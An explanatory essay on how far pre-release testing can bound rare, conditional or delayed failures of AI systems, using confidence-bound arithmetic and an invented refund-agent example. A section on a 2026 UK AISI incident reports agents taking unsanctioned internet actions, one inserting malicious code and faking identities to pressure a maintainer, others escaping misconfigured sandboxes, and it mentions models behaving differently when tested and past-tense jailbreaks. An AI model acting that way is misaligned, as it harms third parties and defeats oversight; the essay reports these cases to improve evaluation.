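# Can a single pre-release evaluation certify an AI system whose failures are rare, conditional or delayed?

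## The kinds of failure a single test can miss

A pre-deployment evaluation is a set of tests that a developer or an outside assessor runs on an AI system to help decide whether and how to release it. The tests may be questions with known answers, requests the system should refuse, or long simulated tasks using software tools. A person, or another AI model acting as judge, marks each output as acceptable or as a failure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a survey of risk management for the most capable models, lists how developers respond to the results: they add technical safeguards, restrict access, delay the release or investigate further. Some developers have written down in advance which results lead to which response, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) tabulates a dozen of these frameworks. Under Meta's, a "moderate" risk rating leads to release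 with mitigations, a "high" rating prevents release, and a "critical" rating stops development.

All of these rules turn a test result into an action, so a good deal hangs on what the result means.

### What a clean result can mean

Suppose that an evaluation runs 10,000 trials and none of them fails. People who read that result tend to take away one of three claims, often without noticing which:

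- No failure occurred in the test.
- The failure rate is below some limit.
- The system cannot fail.

"No failure occurred" describes past events. If the judge marked the outputs correctly, it stays true whatever happens after release. "The failure rate is below some limit" is an inference from those events to future ones. It needs a number for the limit, a confidence level, and the conditions under which it holds. The conditions matter because the same system may fail once in a million conversations of one sort and once in ten of another. "The system cannot fail" covers every input and every run. Testing can't show this by trying every possibility, because a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10^94 possible continuations only 20 tokens long (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*).

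To certify a system is to state, with a given confidence and for stated conditions, that its failure rate is below a stated limit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in much the same way. Its procedure runs the system on tasks drawn from a fixed distribution of expected use and stops when it can guarantee that P(R < ε) ≥ 1 − α. Here R is the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen, ε is the limit, and α is the tolerated risk of stopping too early, so the confidence level is 1 − α. R is narrower than the overall failure rate because it leaves out the kinds of failure that testing has already found, which the developer may have fixed or planned for.

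Developers seldom commit to claims of this form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that their frameworks typically set no explicit numerical risk thresholds, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power, and that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurance that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Some developers instead write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* argues that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. That seems right for any case that concludes there are no failures because none were seen. The objection is less damaging to a case that states a numerical limit and the conditions under which it holds, though the number can still be wrong if a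 relevant condition was overlooked.

A single failure disproves the claim that a system cannot fail, and even ten million trials without a failure would not prove it. However, one failure in 10,000 trials is still good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, so a system that fails during the test can still be certified as meeting that limit.

### Intermittent, condition-dependent and delayed failures

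An intermittent failure occurs on some runs of the same input but not on others. An input's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour on a single run. Even a well-chosen question can miss such a failure if it is asked only once. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests, running each request 20 times per model with varying random seeds and temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). An AI judge labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones. Its elicitation probability for full compliance was about 40% across those settings, but a tester who tried it once had a 15% chance of recording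 a refusal and missing the failure.

Larsen's percentages should be read with some care. A few of the label changes came from the judge rather than the model. The instability was concentrated in requests for copyrighted text, where the right answer is unclear, and he found none in the 15 requests about self-harm. The models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the rates may be quite different in the largest systems.

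A condition-dependent failure occurs only, or far more often, when a trigger is present. The trigger is a feature of the input or setting, or a combination of features. It can be a trivial change in wording. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training. The trigger can also lie outside the text, such as the time of day, the load on the server or, for a model that can tell when it is being tested, the absence of a test.

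The distinction between these two kinds depends partly on what the tester can observe. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that degraded the answers of its Claude models in August and September 2025. One was in the code that picks out the most likely next words. It returned wrong results only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is the group of requests that a server processes together). Users couldn't see the batch size, so for them the same prompt worked on one request and failed on the next. An engineer who could see the batch size would have called the failure condition-dependent. Another bug sent requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests across servers. Anthropic acknowledged that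 its evaluations had not captured the degradation users were reporting.

The distinction still matters when planning a test. Repeating the same input will eventually reveal an intermittent failure, but not a failure whose trigger never occurs during the test. If a fault appears only when the server is busy, a million repeats on a quiet test server can all pass.

A delayed failure appears only after many steps, a long history or the passage of time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that developers evaluate many controls on model behaviour using short interactions, whereas the most severe risks build up gradually. It cites the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025; the chat records contained months of harmful advice from ChatGPT across many separate conversations. A test made of single short conversations cannot reproduce such a history.

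### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model can return different outputs for the same input, so one trial per input may not be enough. Testers used to ordinary software, which mostly returns the same output each time, may not expect this. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. The model then computes the next scores from the text including that token, so one unusual draw can change the rest of the reply.

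Computers make these draws with a pseudo-random number generator, so a tester who fixes its starting value, or seed, and holds everything else constant gets the same reply again. A simpler option is to set the temperature to 0, which makes the software always take the token with the highest score, although in practice the outputs still vary.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the reason to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) as 0.1. A busy server puts more requests into each batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up the numbers for each request, which shifts the scores slightly. When two tokens are nearly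 tied, a slight shift can swap their ranking. The server would give the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no single user controls what everyone else sends.

The company asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the engineers replaced the routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes similar work on another serving system, attributes the differences to the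 same cause.

Such swaps are rare per token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model running alone with the same model in batches of 32 and found that the top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. Every change occurred where the top two candidates were nearly tied, and none occurred when they repeated the run alone. In one set-up, batches of 8 or 16 changed the scores at more than half of the steps when the input was 384 tokens long but at none when it was 512, so someone who tested only at 512 would conclude that the system was deterministic.

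It is harmless for a chatbot to write "Queens" in one run and "New York City" in another. An agent is a system that also takes actions, and some of its words determine which ones. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent that receives the same message in several runs. It may ask a clarifying question in one run, look up the account in another, and recommend passing the case to a human in a third, and from then on the runs have different histories. Agents also read live databases and web pages, which change between runs, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) adds that a provider may put a new version of a model behind an unchanged name. Fixing the seed or setting the temperature to 0 does not prevent these changes.

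### A customer-service agent with three faults

An invented example makes it possible to know the faults in advance and ask what a test would have found. A company is about to release a customer-service agent that will handle one million conversations a month. A failure is a refund that the company's own rules forbid. Before release, the company tests the agent once, on 10,000 conversations, and stops each one at step 50, where a step is one message or one use of a tool. The agent has these faults:

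| Fault | When it strikes | Live failures a month | Chance that the test shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, intermittent | Any conversation, with chance 1 in 20,000 | 50 | about 39% |
| B, condition-dependent | Half of the conversations that contain its trigger: 1 in 100,000 in the test, 1 in 500 in live use | 1,000 | about 5% |
| C, delayed | 1% of sessions that pass step 200, as 2% of live sessions do | 200 | 0 |

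The last column assumes that the judge recognises every failure and that conversations are independent. Real faults can cluster, though. In Anthropic's routing bug, a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. If a fault appears in a test conversation with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or about 1 − e^(−np) when p is small. For Fault A, np is 10,000/20,000 = 0.5, which gives 39%.

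Fault B has a trigger that appears in one of every 100,000 conversations in the test distribution, the mix of situations from which the test cases come. The exposure, which is the number of trials multiplied by the chance that one trial contains the trigger, is therefore only 0.1. Half of triggered conversations fail, so the expected number of failures, np, is 0.05, and the chance of seeing the fault is about 5%. The trigger is 200 times as common in the live distribution, the mix of situations that customers actually bring. Fault C cannot begin before step 200 and the test ends at step 50, so even a test of ten million conversations would miss it.

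The chance that the whole test finds no failures is 0.607 × 0.951 × 1, or about 58%. The agent will then fail 1,250 times a month, or once in every 800 conversations.

When the test detects any fault, about 88% of the time it detects only Fault A, the rarest of the three in live use. The company would repair Fault A and feel reassured, but 1,200 of the 1,250 monthly failures would remain.

A clean test run does limit the plausible failure rate, but only for conversations like those in the test. Ten thousand such conversations without a failure support a ceiling of roughly 1 failure in 3,300, at 95% confidence. That ceiling is correct for these conversations, since the agent fails in about 1 of 18,000 of them. But a manager who applied it to live traffic would expect at most 300 bad refunds a month and get 1,250.

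## How many clean trials a failure-rate claim needs

The ceiling of roughly 1 in 3,300 comes from a short calculation. Assume that every trial fails with the same chance p and that no trial affects another. The chance that n trials all pass is then (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 1 in 20 chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

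This p is the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at the chosen confidence level of 95%. For 10,000 clean trials, p is 0.0002995, or 1 in 3,339.

Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever they read of an operation with no complications. They give the rule for samples of more than 30 patients.

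The 3/n figure is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, describes how using the limit as an estimate can make a side effect look more common than it is. Regulators tell companies to use 3/n as the listed frequency of a side effect that no trial participant had but that doctors reported once the drug was on sale. The customer-service agent's upper limit is similarly too high, at more than five times its true failure rate in test conversations.

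The 95% means that if a system's true failure rate is at or above the ceiling, a test of this size will come out clean at most 1 time in 20. The chance that this particular system is below the ceiling may not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

The equation also works in reverse, for planning. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use it to choose the size of small medical trials. Up to 31% of patients on a certain cancer drug lose some hearing. If seven patients take an added protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, the researchers can say with 90% confidence that the rate under the new treatment is below 31%. AI developers usually want much lower limits than that, and the number of trials grows in proportion:

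| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed if none fails | If one fails | If three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 773 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 7,752 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,400 | 77,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 775,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.74 million | 7.75 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.74 billion | 7.75 billion |

These figures are all for 95% confidence, and the larger ones are rounded. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many trials, because the 3 in 3/n becomes 6.9, while a failure-rate limit ten times lower takes ten times as many.

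### When some trials fail

The last two columns use the exact binomial bound, which extends the same idea to a run with k failures. The bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer failures in n trials is 5%. For one failure, the equation is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05. In a run of 10,000, one failure raises the ceiling from 1 in 3,339 to about 1 in 2,110, and three failures raise it to about 1 in 1,290. A company that needs a ceiling of only 1 in 1,000 could accept up to four failures in that run.

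The tester has to fix the number of trials and the permitted failures in advance. A tester might plan 2,995 trials, see one failure, and continue to 4,742 because the table allows one failure at that number. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 could then pass at either point, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Testers who want to check results as they arrive need a bound designed for that.

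Repairing the fault and removing the failure from the count is worse, because the repaired system is a different system. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a bad repair can introduce a new fault and do unlimited damage. They see running the repaired software for a long time without failure as the only way to regain confidence. In practice, the company can either keep the failure in its count or repair the fault and restart the trials from zero.

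### The wrong conversations, counted correctly

The invented agent makes 1,250 forbidden refunds a month, against a ceiling of 300. The company missed this because it tested the wrong conversations rather than too few. If it had drawn its 10,000 conversations from live traffic and let each one run to its natural end, it would have expected 12 or 13 failures, and the chance of seeing none would have been about 4 in a million.

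Making the same test bigger would not help. With a million test conversations the company would expect about 55 failures, and the exact bound would be about 69 per million. It would then have a much more precise figure, and one even further from the 1,250 that customers will see. (It might find and repair Fault B along the way, since about five of the 55 failures would come from it.)

Littlewood and Strigini made this point about conventional software in 1993. They wrote that reliability is a property of a product in a particular environment, and that they knew of no way to predict a program's reliability under one mix of inputs from tests under another.

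### Repeated prompts, missed failures and long lists

Even for the test distribution, 10,000 runs can be worth far fewer than 10,000 independent trials.

Suppose the company writes 1,000 prompts and runs each one 10 times. If a prompt that fails once is likely to fail again, the later runs add little information. The correlation between two runs of the same prompt, written ρ, is 0 when one run gives no information about the next and 1 when all runs of a prompt agree. With m runs per prompt, the equivalent number of independent trials is the total number of runs divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 10 runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 10,000 runs give about as much information as 1,800 independent trials. If none of the runs fails, the test supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 600.

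A correlation of 0.5 might come from a fault like Fault B, which occurs half the time when its trigger is present. When a fault affects only a few prompts, the correlation ρ is roughly the probability of eliciting it on those prompts. Ten runs of a prompt that contains the trigger will almost certainly expose Fault B. Fault A can occur in any conversation, so its correlation is close to zero, and repeating a prompt tests for it as well as using a new one.

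A clean test gives no information about ρ, since there are no failures to compare. The tester has to use a value from earlier tests of similar systems or assume the worst case, ρ = 1. Assuming ρ = 1 means counting prompts instead of runs, and 1,000 prompts support a failure-rate ceiling of only 1 in 334.

For a fixed number of runs, a new prompt is always at least as informative about the overall failure rate as another run of an old one. Repeats make sense when new prompts are expensive. If writing and checking a new prompt costs c times as much as one run, the best number of runs per prompt is √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ). With c = 25, that is 5 runs when ρ = 0.5 and 15 when ρ = 0.1. Repeats are also the right choice when one particular prompt matters, such as a request for weapon instructions or a prompt that exposed a fault before a repair. The quantity of interest is then that prompt's elicitation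 probability, and the zero-failure bound applies only to that prompt's runs. A model that refuses a request in all 20 of Larsen's runs could still comply with up to 14% of further attempts.

Failures that the judge misses also reduce the effective number of trials. If the judge recognises only a fraction s of the failures, the recorded failure rate is s × p, and the ceiling on the true rate rises to 3/(n × s). With a judge that catches 80% of failures, 10,000 trials are equivalent to 8,000. After also accounting for the repeated prompts, the company has about 1,450 effective trials and a ceiling of roughly 1 in 485. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical reviewers, advises them to ask of any report of zero harms how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long.

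The company can measure s by planting known failures among the transcripts, but the same arithmetic limits what it can conclude. If the judge catches all 59 of 59 planted failures, the company can be 95% confident that the judge catches at least 95% of failures like those. Real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones. And if the judge cannot detect one kind of failure, perhaps because its instructions omit a clause in the refund rules, running more trials will not reveal that kind.

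False alarms do less harm to a clean result than missed failures do, but when failures are rare, false alarms can far outnumber them. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical screening, works through a condition that affects 1 person in 250,000. If the test wrongly flags just 1 healthy person in 13,000, fewer than 5% of positives are real. The agent's test has a similar problem. If the judge wrongly flags 1 good conversation in 1,000, the company can expect about ten false alarms in 10,000 conversations, and an average of about 0.5 real failures. A person can read ten flagged transcripts in an afternoon, but finding a failure the judge missed means reading the other 9,990.

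Claims about many behaviours need more trials than a claim about one. Suppose the company tests for 20 kinds of misconduct, each with its own 500 prompts, and all 10,000 runs pass. The ceiling on the failure rate for each kind is 3/500, or 1 in 167, compared with about 1 in 3,300 if all 10,000 runs had tested for the same kind. Each of the 20 claims also carries its own 5% risk of error. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one claim is wrong could be as high as 64%. To be 95% confident in all 20 at once, the company can divide the 5% by 20 and claim each ceiling at 99.75% confidence. This raises each ceiling from 3/n to about 6/n, where n is the number of prompts for each kind, or about 1 in 83.

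This penalty doesn't apply when the judge checks every conversation for all 20 kinds of misconduct. The company can count any of them as a failure, so a clean run of n conversations bounds their combined rate at 3/n. This design is usually better where possible, but many kinds of misconduct will never come up unless someone writes a prompt to elicit them.

### Ten runs out of 122

A case from the summer of 2026 raises most of these difficulties. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an AI agent to break into. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project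 and invented false identities to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, and the exact 95% interval runs from 4.0% to 14.6%. (This is a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% risk of error at each end.) The interval assumes 122 independent runs of one system, and that is not what AISI had. Its counts imply that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 9 of the 10 runs:

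| Model | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| The other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | up to 6.6% (one-sided) |

The pooled 8.2% therefore depends mostly on how many of the runs AISI happened to give to Mythos 5.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI stresses that the 19 actions it catalogued clustered into a few connected behaviours, most of them from one sustained line of activity. The intervals must therefore understate the uncertainty, but the published counts aren't enough to calculate by how much.

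The test settings matter more than any of this. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its permitted scope. These conditions may well have raised the rate, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The 4% to 14.6% range is therefore not an estimate or an upper limit for the public versions of these models. It is also not a forecast for AISI's next test, because the institute has since tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

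Some agents used deception without being told to, even in runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. These runs refute any claim that the models would not do this in that set-up.

A review by Anthropic found a much lower failure rate. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model reached the open internet from a supposedly sealed environment and broke into a real organisation. That is 1 in 47,000, with an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000. But the models got out because someone had misconfigured the environment, and most runs may never have given the model a way out. If only 300 runs had been exposed in this way, the rate among them would be 1 in 100. A tester would want the number of exposed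 runs as the denominator.

### The limit for very low rates

For some systems, even 1 failure in a million trials is far too many. The standard in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that this limit still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. A high volume of conversations has the same effect for a chatbot. The refund company handles 12 million conversations a year, so for a 90% chance of a year without a forbidden refund, it would need a failure rate below about 1 in 114 million. Showing that by testing would take about 340 million clean conversations.

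Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the testing time for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in about 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until its first failure would take more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

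They also examined two ways around the problem. The first is to find and repair bugs, fit a curve to the falling failure rate, and extrapolate. For one experimental program, the curve predicted that the required rate would be reached after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs. Littlewood and Strigini found the same problem in the records of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the frequent faults early, so those that remain are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

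The other way is redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million inputs, and their failures are independent, a system that takes their majority vote should fail about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini say a likely reason is that some inputs are harder than others and cause several programs to fail at once. A company that adds a second AI model to check its agent's refunds can't assume independence either, so it can't multiply two failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and claim 1 in a million. It has to test the pair together, which takes three million clean trials.

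Driverless cars brought this argument to a wider public. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. This is the 3/n rule with miles in place of trials. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12 and a half years to cover that distance.

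Companies have since put far more than 100 cars on the road. In a peer-reviewed study, Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the operator Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with a benchmark for human drivers and found substantially fewer injury crashes. That mileage is enough to be informative about injuries but not deaths, because human drivers would be expected to cause only about 0.6 deaths over the same distance. Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic still holds for deaths. The evidence on injuries was collected after release, while the cars were carrying passengers.

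AI developers have one advantage over aircraft engineers in that they can run thousands of conversations at once, each often taking less than a minute. Three billion trials at one cent each would cost $30 million, which is a lot but not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini's follow-up, *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on* (2011), expects faster computers to allow much longer tests, so that the limit becomes whether anyone can trust the test equipment and the method of judging the outputs. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the common belief that they had set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on the failure rate anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. For a language model, I expect the judge and the choice of conversations to become the limit long before the computing budget does.

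### What earlier evidence can save

The trial counts so far ignore anything the company knew before the test. Littlewood and Strigini show that a clean run supports little without such knowledge. Under their version of complete prior ignorance, t hours of failure-free running give a 50:50 chance of another t hours without failure. For the agent, 10,000 clean conversations give an even chance that the next 10,000 will be clean. The chance of a clean month of a million conversations is about 1%, even if live traffic matches the test perfectly.

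Bayesian methods combine the test results with earlier knowledge, expressed as a prior probability for each possible failure rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that using earlier knowledge matters most when no failures have occurred, because different priors meant to represent ignorance then give conflicting answers. After 10,000 clean trials, one standard prior gives an expected failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and another gives half that. Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious 95% upper limit can lead to bad decisions if someone later treats it as the expected rate. They advise being candid about what one knows rather than deliberately pessimistic.

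The difficulty is that few assessors can defend a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues have developed, asks for less. The assessor states one belief that he or she can justify, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with it. Suppose that the belief is a probability θ that the system never fails in the way under test, and that the company wants to show a rate below some limit L. The least favourable prior places all the remaining probability just above L, because of all the systems that miss the limit, those are the likeliest to pass. After n clean trials, the probability that the system meets the limit is at least

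θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)^n).

For a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a final probability of 95%, the number of clean trials depends heavily on θ:

| Prior probability that the system never fails | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,140 |
| 50% | 2,940 |
| 80% | 1,560 |
| 90% | 750 |
| 95% | 0 |

An even prior barely reduces the usual 2,995 trials, and a sceptic needs more than 2,995. Only someone who was already nearly convinced needs far fewer, so the case for running fewer trials depends on whether that confidence was justified.

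A record of earlier products is one possible reason. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and there is no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company with five successful agents, that is 6/7, or 86%. If success meant a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the company would then need about 1,280 clean trials to show that the new agent's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But it would need some 30,000 clean conversations from each of the five earlier agents to know that they had succeeded. The new agent would also have to resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between pieces of software. A company that has just replaced the underlying language model can make only a weak case that its new agent is similar.

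A better reason is a design that blocks the failure. It is hard to believe that a language model choosing its words at random will never approve a bad refund, but a short piece of ordinary code can check each refund against the rules before any money moves. It is easier to believe that this code will never let a bad refund through, particularly if someone has proved it correct. Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof can contain errors and that it applies to a formal description of the product, which may not match the product in use. Still, a check of this kind works the same way in a test conversation and a live one.

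Without such a check, a strong prior can increase false confidence. Suppose the company's managers had been 90% sure that their agent never gives forbidden refunds. After 10,000 clean conversations, they would use the formula and become 99.9995% sure that it fails less than once in 1,000. They would be right about the test conversations, but the agent would fail once in 800 conversations in live use.

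## Choosing the conditions to test

Fault B's trigger appeared in 1 of every 100,000 test conversations but 1 of every 500 live ones, which is why the refund company learned so little from its test. To avoid this, a tester needs a description of the distribution of live conversations before writing any tests.

Software engineers call such a description an operational profile. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, set out the method in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993). A profile lists the non-overlapping tasks a system will have to do and the probability of each. Musa built it in five steps, identifying who buys the system, who uses it, which modes it runs in, which functions the users need, and which operations the finished software performs. For the refund agent, the users include honest shoppers, confused shoppers and fraudsters, and the modes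 include the weeks after Christmas. One of the operations is a refund on an order that the customer paid for with two payment methods.

Musa took the probabilities from records of earlier systems where he could. The agent has no live history before release, but the company has transcripts from the human staff who used to do the job, and its order database records how customers pay. The transcripts are an imperfect guide because people may treat a machine differently. Some will try to talk it into refunds they would not ask a person for.

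### Sampling the rare conversations more heavily

Suppose Fault B's trigger is a combination of two features: the customer paid partly with a gift card and wants the refund in a foreign currency. In live use, 4% of conversations involve a gift card, 5% involve a foreign currency and 0.2% involve both. The company can divide conversations into four groups, or strata, and decide how many tests each one gets:

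| Stratum | Share of live use | Tests in the original plan | Tests in a stratified plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 91.2% | 9,890 | 7,000 |
| Foreign currency only | 4.8% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Gift card only | 3.8% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.1 on average | 1,000 |

Fault B causes a failure in half of the conversations that contain its trigger, so the 1,000 tests in the last stratum produce about 500 failures. The original 10,000 tests had a 95% chance of producing none.

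The raw result of the stratified plan would be alarming, and wrong as a forecast. Five hundred failures in 10,000 tests is 5%, or 50,000 bad refunds a month. To recover the live rate, the company multiplies each stratum's failure rate by that stratum's share of live use and adds up the results:

live failure rate = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + W₃p₃ + W₄p₄,

where W is the share and p the failure rate in the test. The last stratum contributes 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001, which is 1,000 bad refunds a month, the correct figure for Fault B. If the shares are exact, the 95% margin of error is only about 60 refunds either way. To measure Fault B that precisely with conversations drawn at random from live traffic, the company would need about a million of them.

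The shares are rarely exact, though, and an error in a share produces a proportional error in the forecast. If the company had used the proportions of its original test as the weights, it would have forecast 5 bad refunds a month instead of 1,000. If it instead estimated the share from 10,000 past conversations and found 20 with both features, the true share could plausibly be from 12 to 31 per 10,000, so the forecast would range from about 610 to 1,540. Counting features in old records doesn't require running the agent, so the company could search a million past orders, which would cut the uncertainty in the share to about 4%.

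Oversampling also loosens the bound on the live failure rate. If all 10,000 stratified tests had passed, the zero-failure bound would have been about 1 in 2,560, compared with 1 in 3,339 for 10,000 random live conversations, because the stratified plan runs fewer tests on the ordinary conversations that make up most of the traffic. That seems a small drawback given that the plan includes 1,000 tests in a stratum that the original plan would almost certainly have missed.

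This approach depends on someone thinking of the right stratum, but a rough guess can be enough. If the company suspected gift cards but not foreign currencies, 1,000 tests drawn from live gift-card conversations would include about 50 with a foreign currency and produce about 25 failures. Anyone reading those transcripts would soon notice the currencies. If nobody suspected either feature, stratifying by something else wouldn't help, so it is sensible to keep part of the budget for conversations drawn at random from live records. Five thousand of those would have a better than 99% chance of showing Fault B at least once.

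Some strata deserve extra tests because failures in them do more harm, even if those failures have little effect on the overall rate. In a post on protecting the well-being of its users, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests involving clear risk. If such requests made up 1 in 1,000 conversations (an invented share), the other 1.4% would add 14 failures per million conversations. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about ten risky requests and would most likely show no failures among them. It makes more sense to set a separate failure limit for a stratum like this than to rely on the overall average.

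### Too many combinations to try

Besides gift cards and currencies, a tester might vary the language, the product, the age of the order, the customer's tone and the speed of the company's database. Ten settings with three values each give 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. Trying each one once would take almost six times the company's whole test budget.

Covering every pair of values takes far fewer tests. There are 45 ways to choose two settings out of ten, and each choice has nine combinations of values, which makes 405 pairs. Each test sets all ten values and so covers 45 pairs, and 15 well-chosen tests can cover all 405. Fewer than 100 tests can cover all 3,240 triples.

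The case for testing combinations of no more than two or three conditions comes from past failures in ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Richard Kuhn of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo, counted how many conditions had to coincide to cause each recorded failure. One or two were enough for 70% of the failures in the Apache web server and 76% in the Mozilla browser. Three or fewer were enough for 89% and 95%, and no failure needed more than six.

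Fault B needs a particular combination of two settings, payment method and currency. If both are on the list of settings, the 15 tests must include that combination at least once. Running each test once would still miss the fault half the time, but running each five times, for 75 runs in all, would have at least a 97% chance of catching it, compared with 5% for the original 10,000 conversations.

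That comparison overstates how well the method works for AI systems, because Fault B behaves like a fault in ordinary software. A programmer writes rules such as "if the customer paid by gift card and the currency is foreign", and each rule usually mentions only a few conditions, which plausibly explains Kuhn's results. A language model has no such list of rules. Every word of the input can affect every word of the output, so a failure may depend on a dozen features that each matter a little. Many of those features, such as the wording of a request, also can't be reduced to three values. Few testers would think to include the change to the past tense that defeated one model's safety training. Testing pairs can still find simple triggers in an AI system with few tests, but Kuhn's percentages can't be used to estimate how many triggers it misses.

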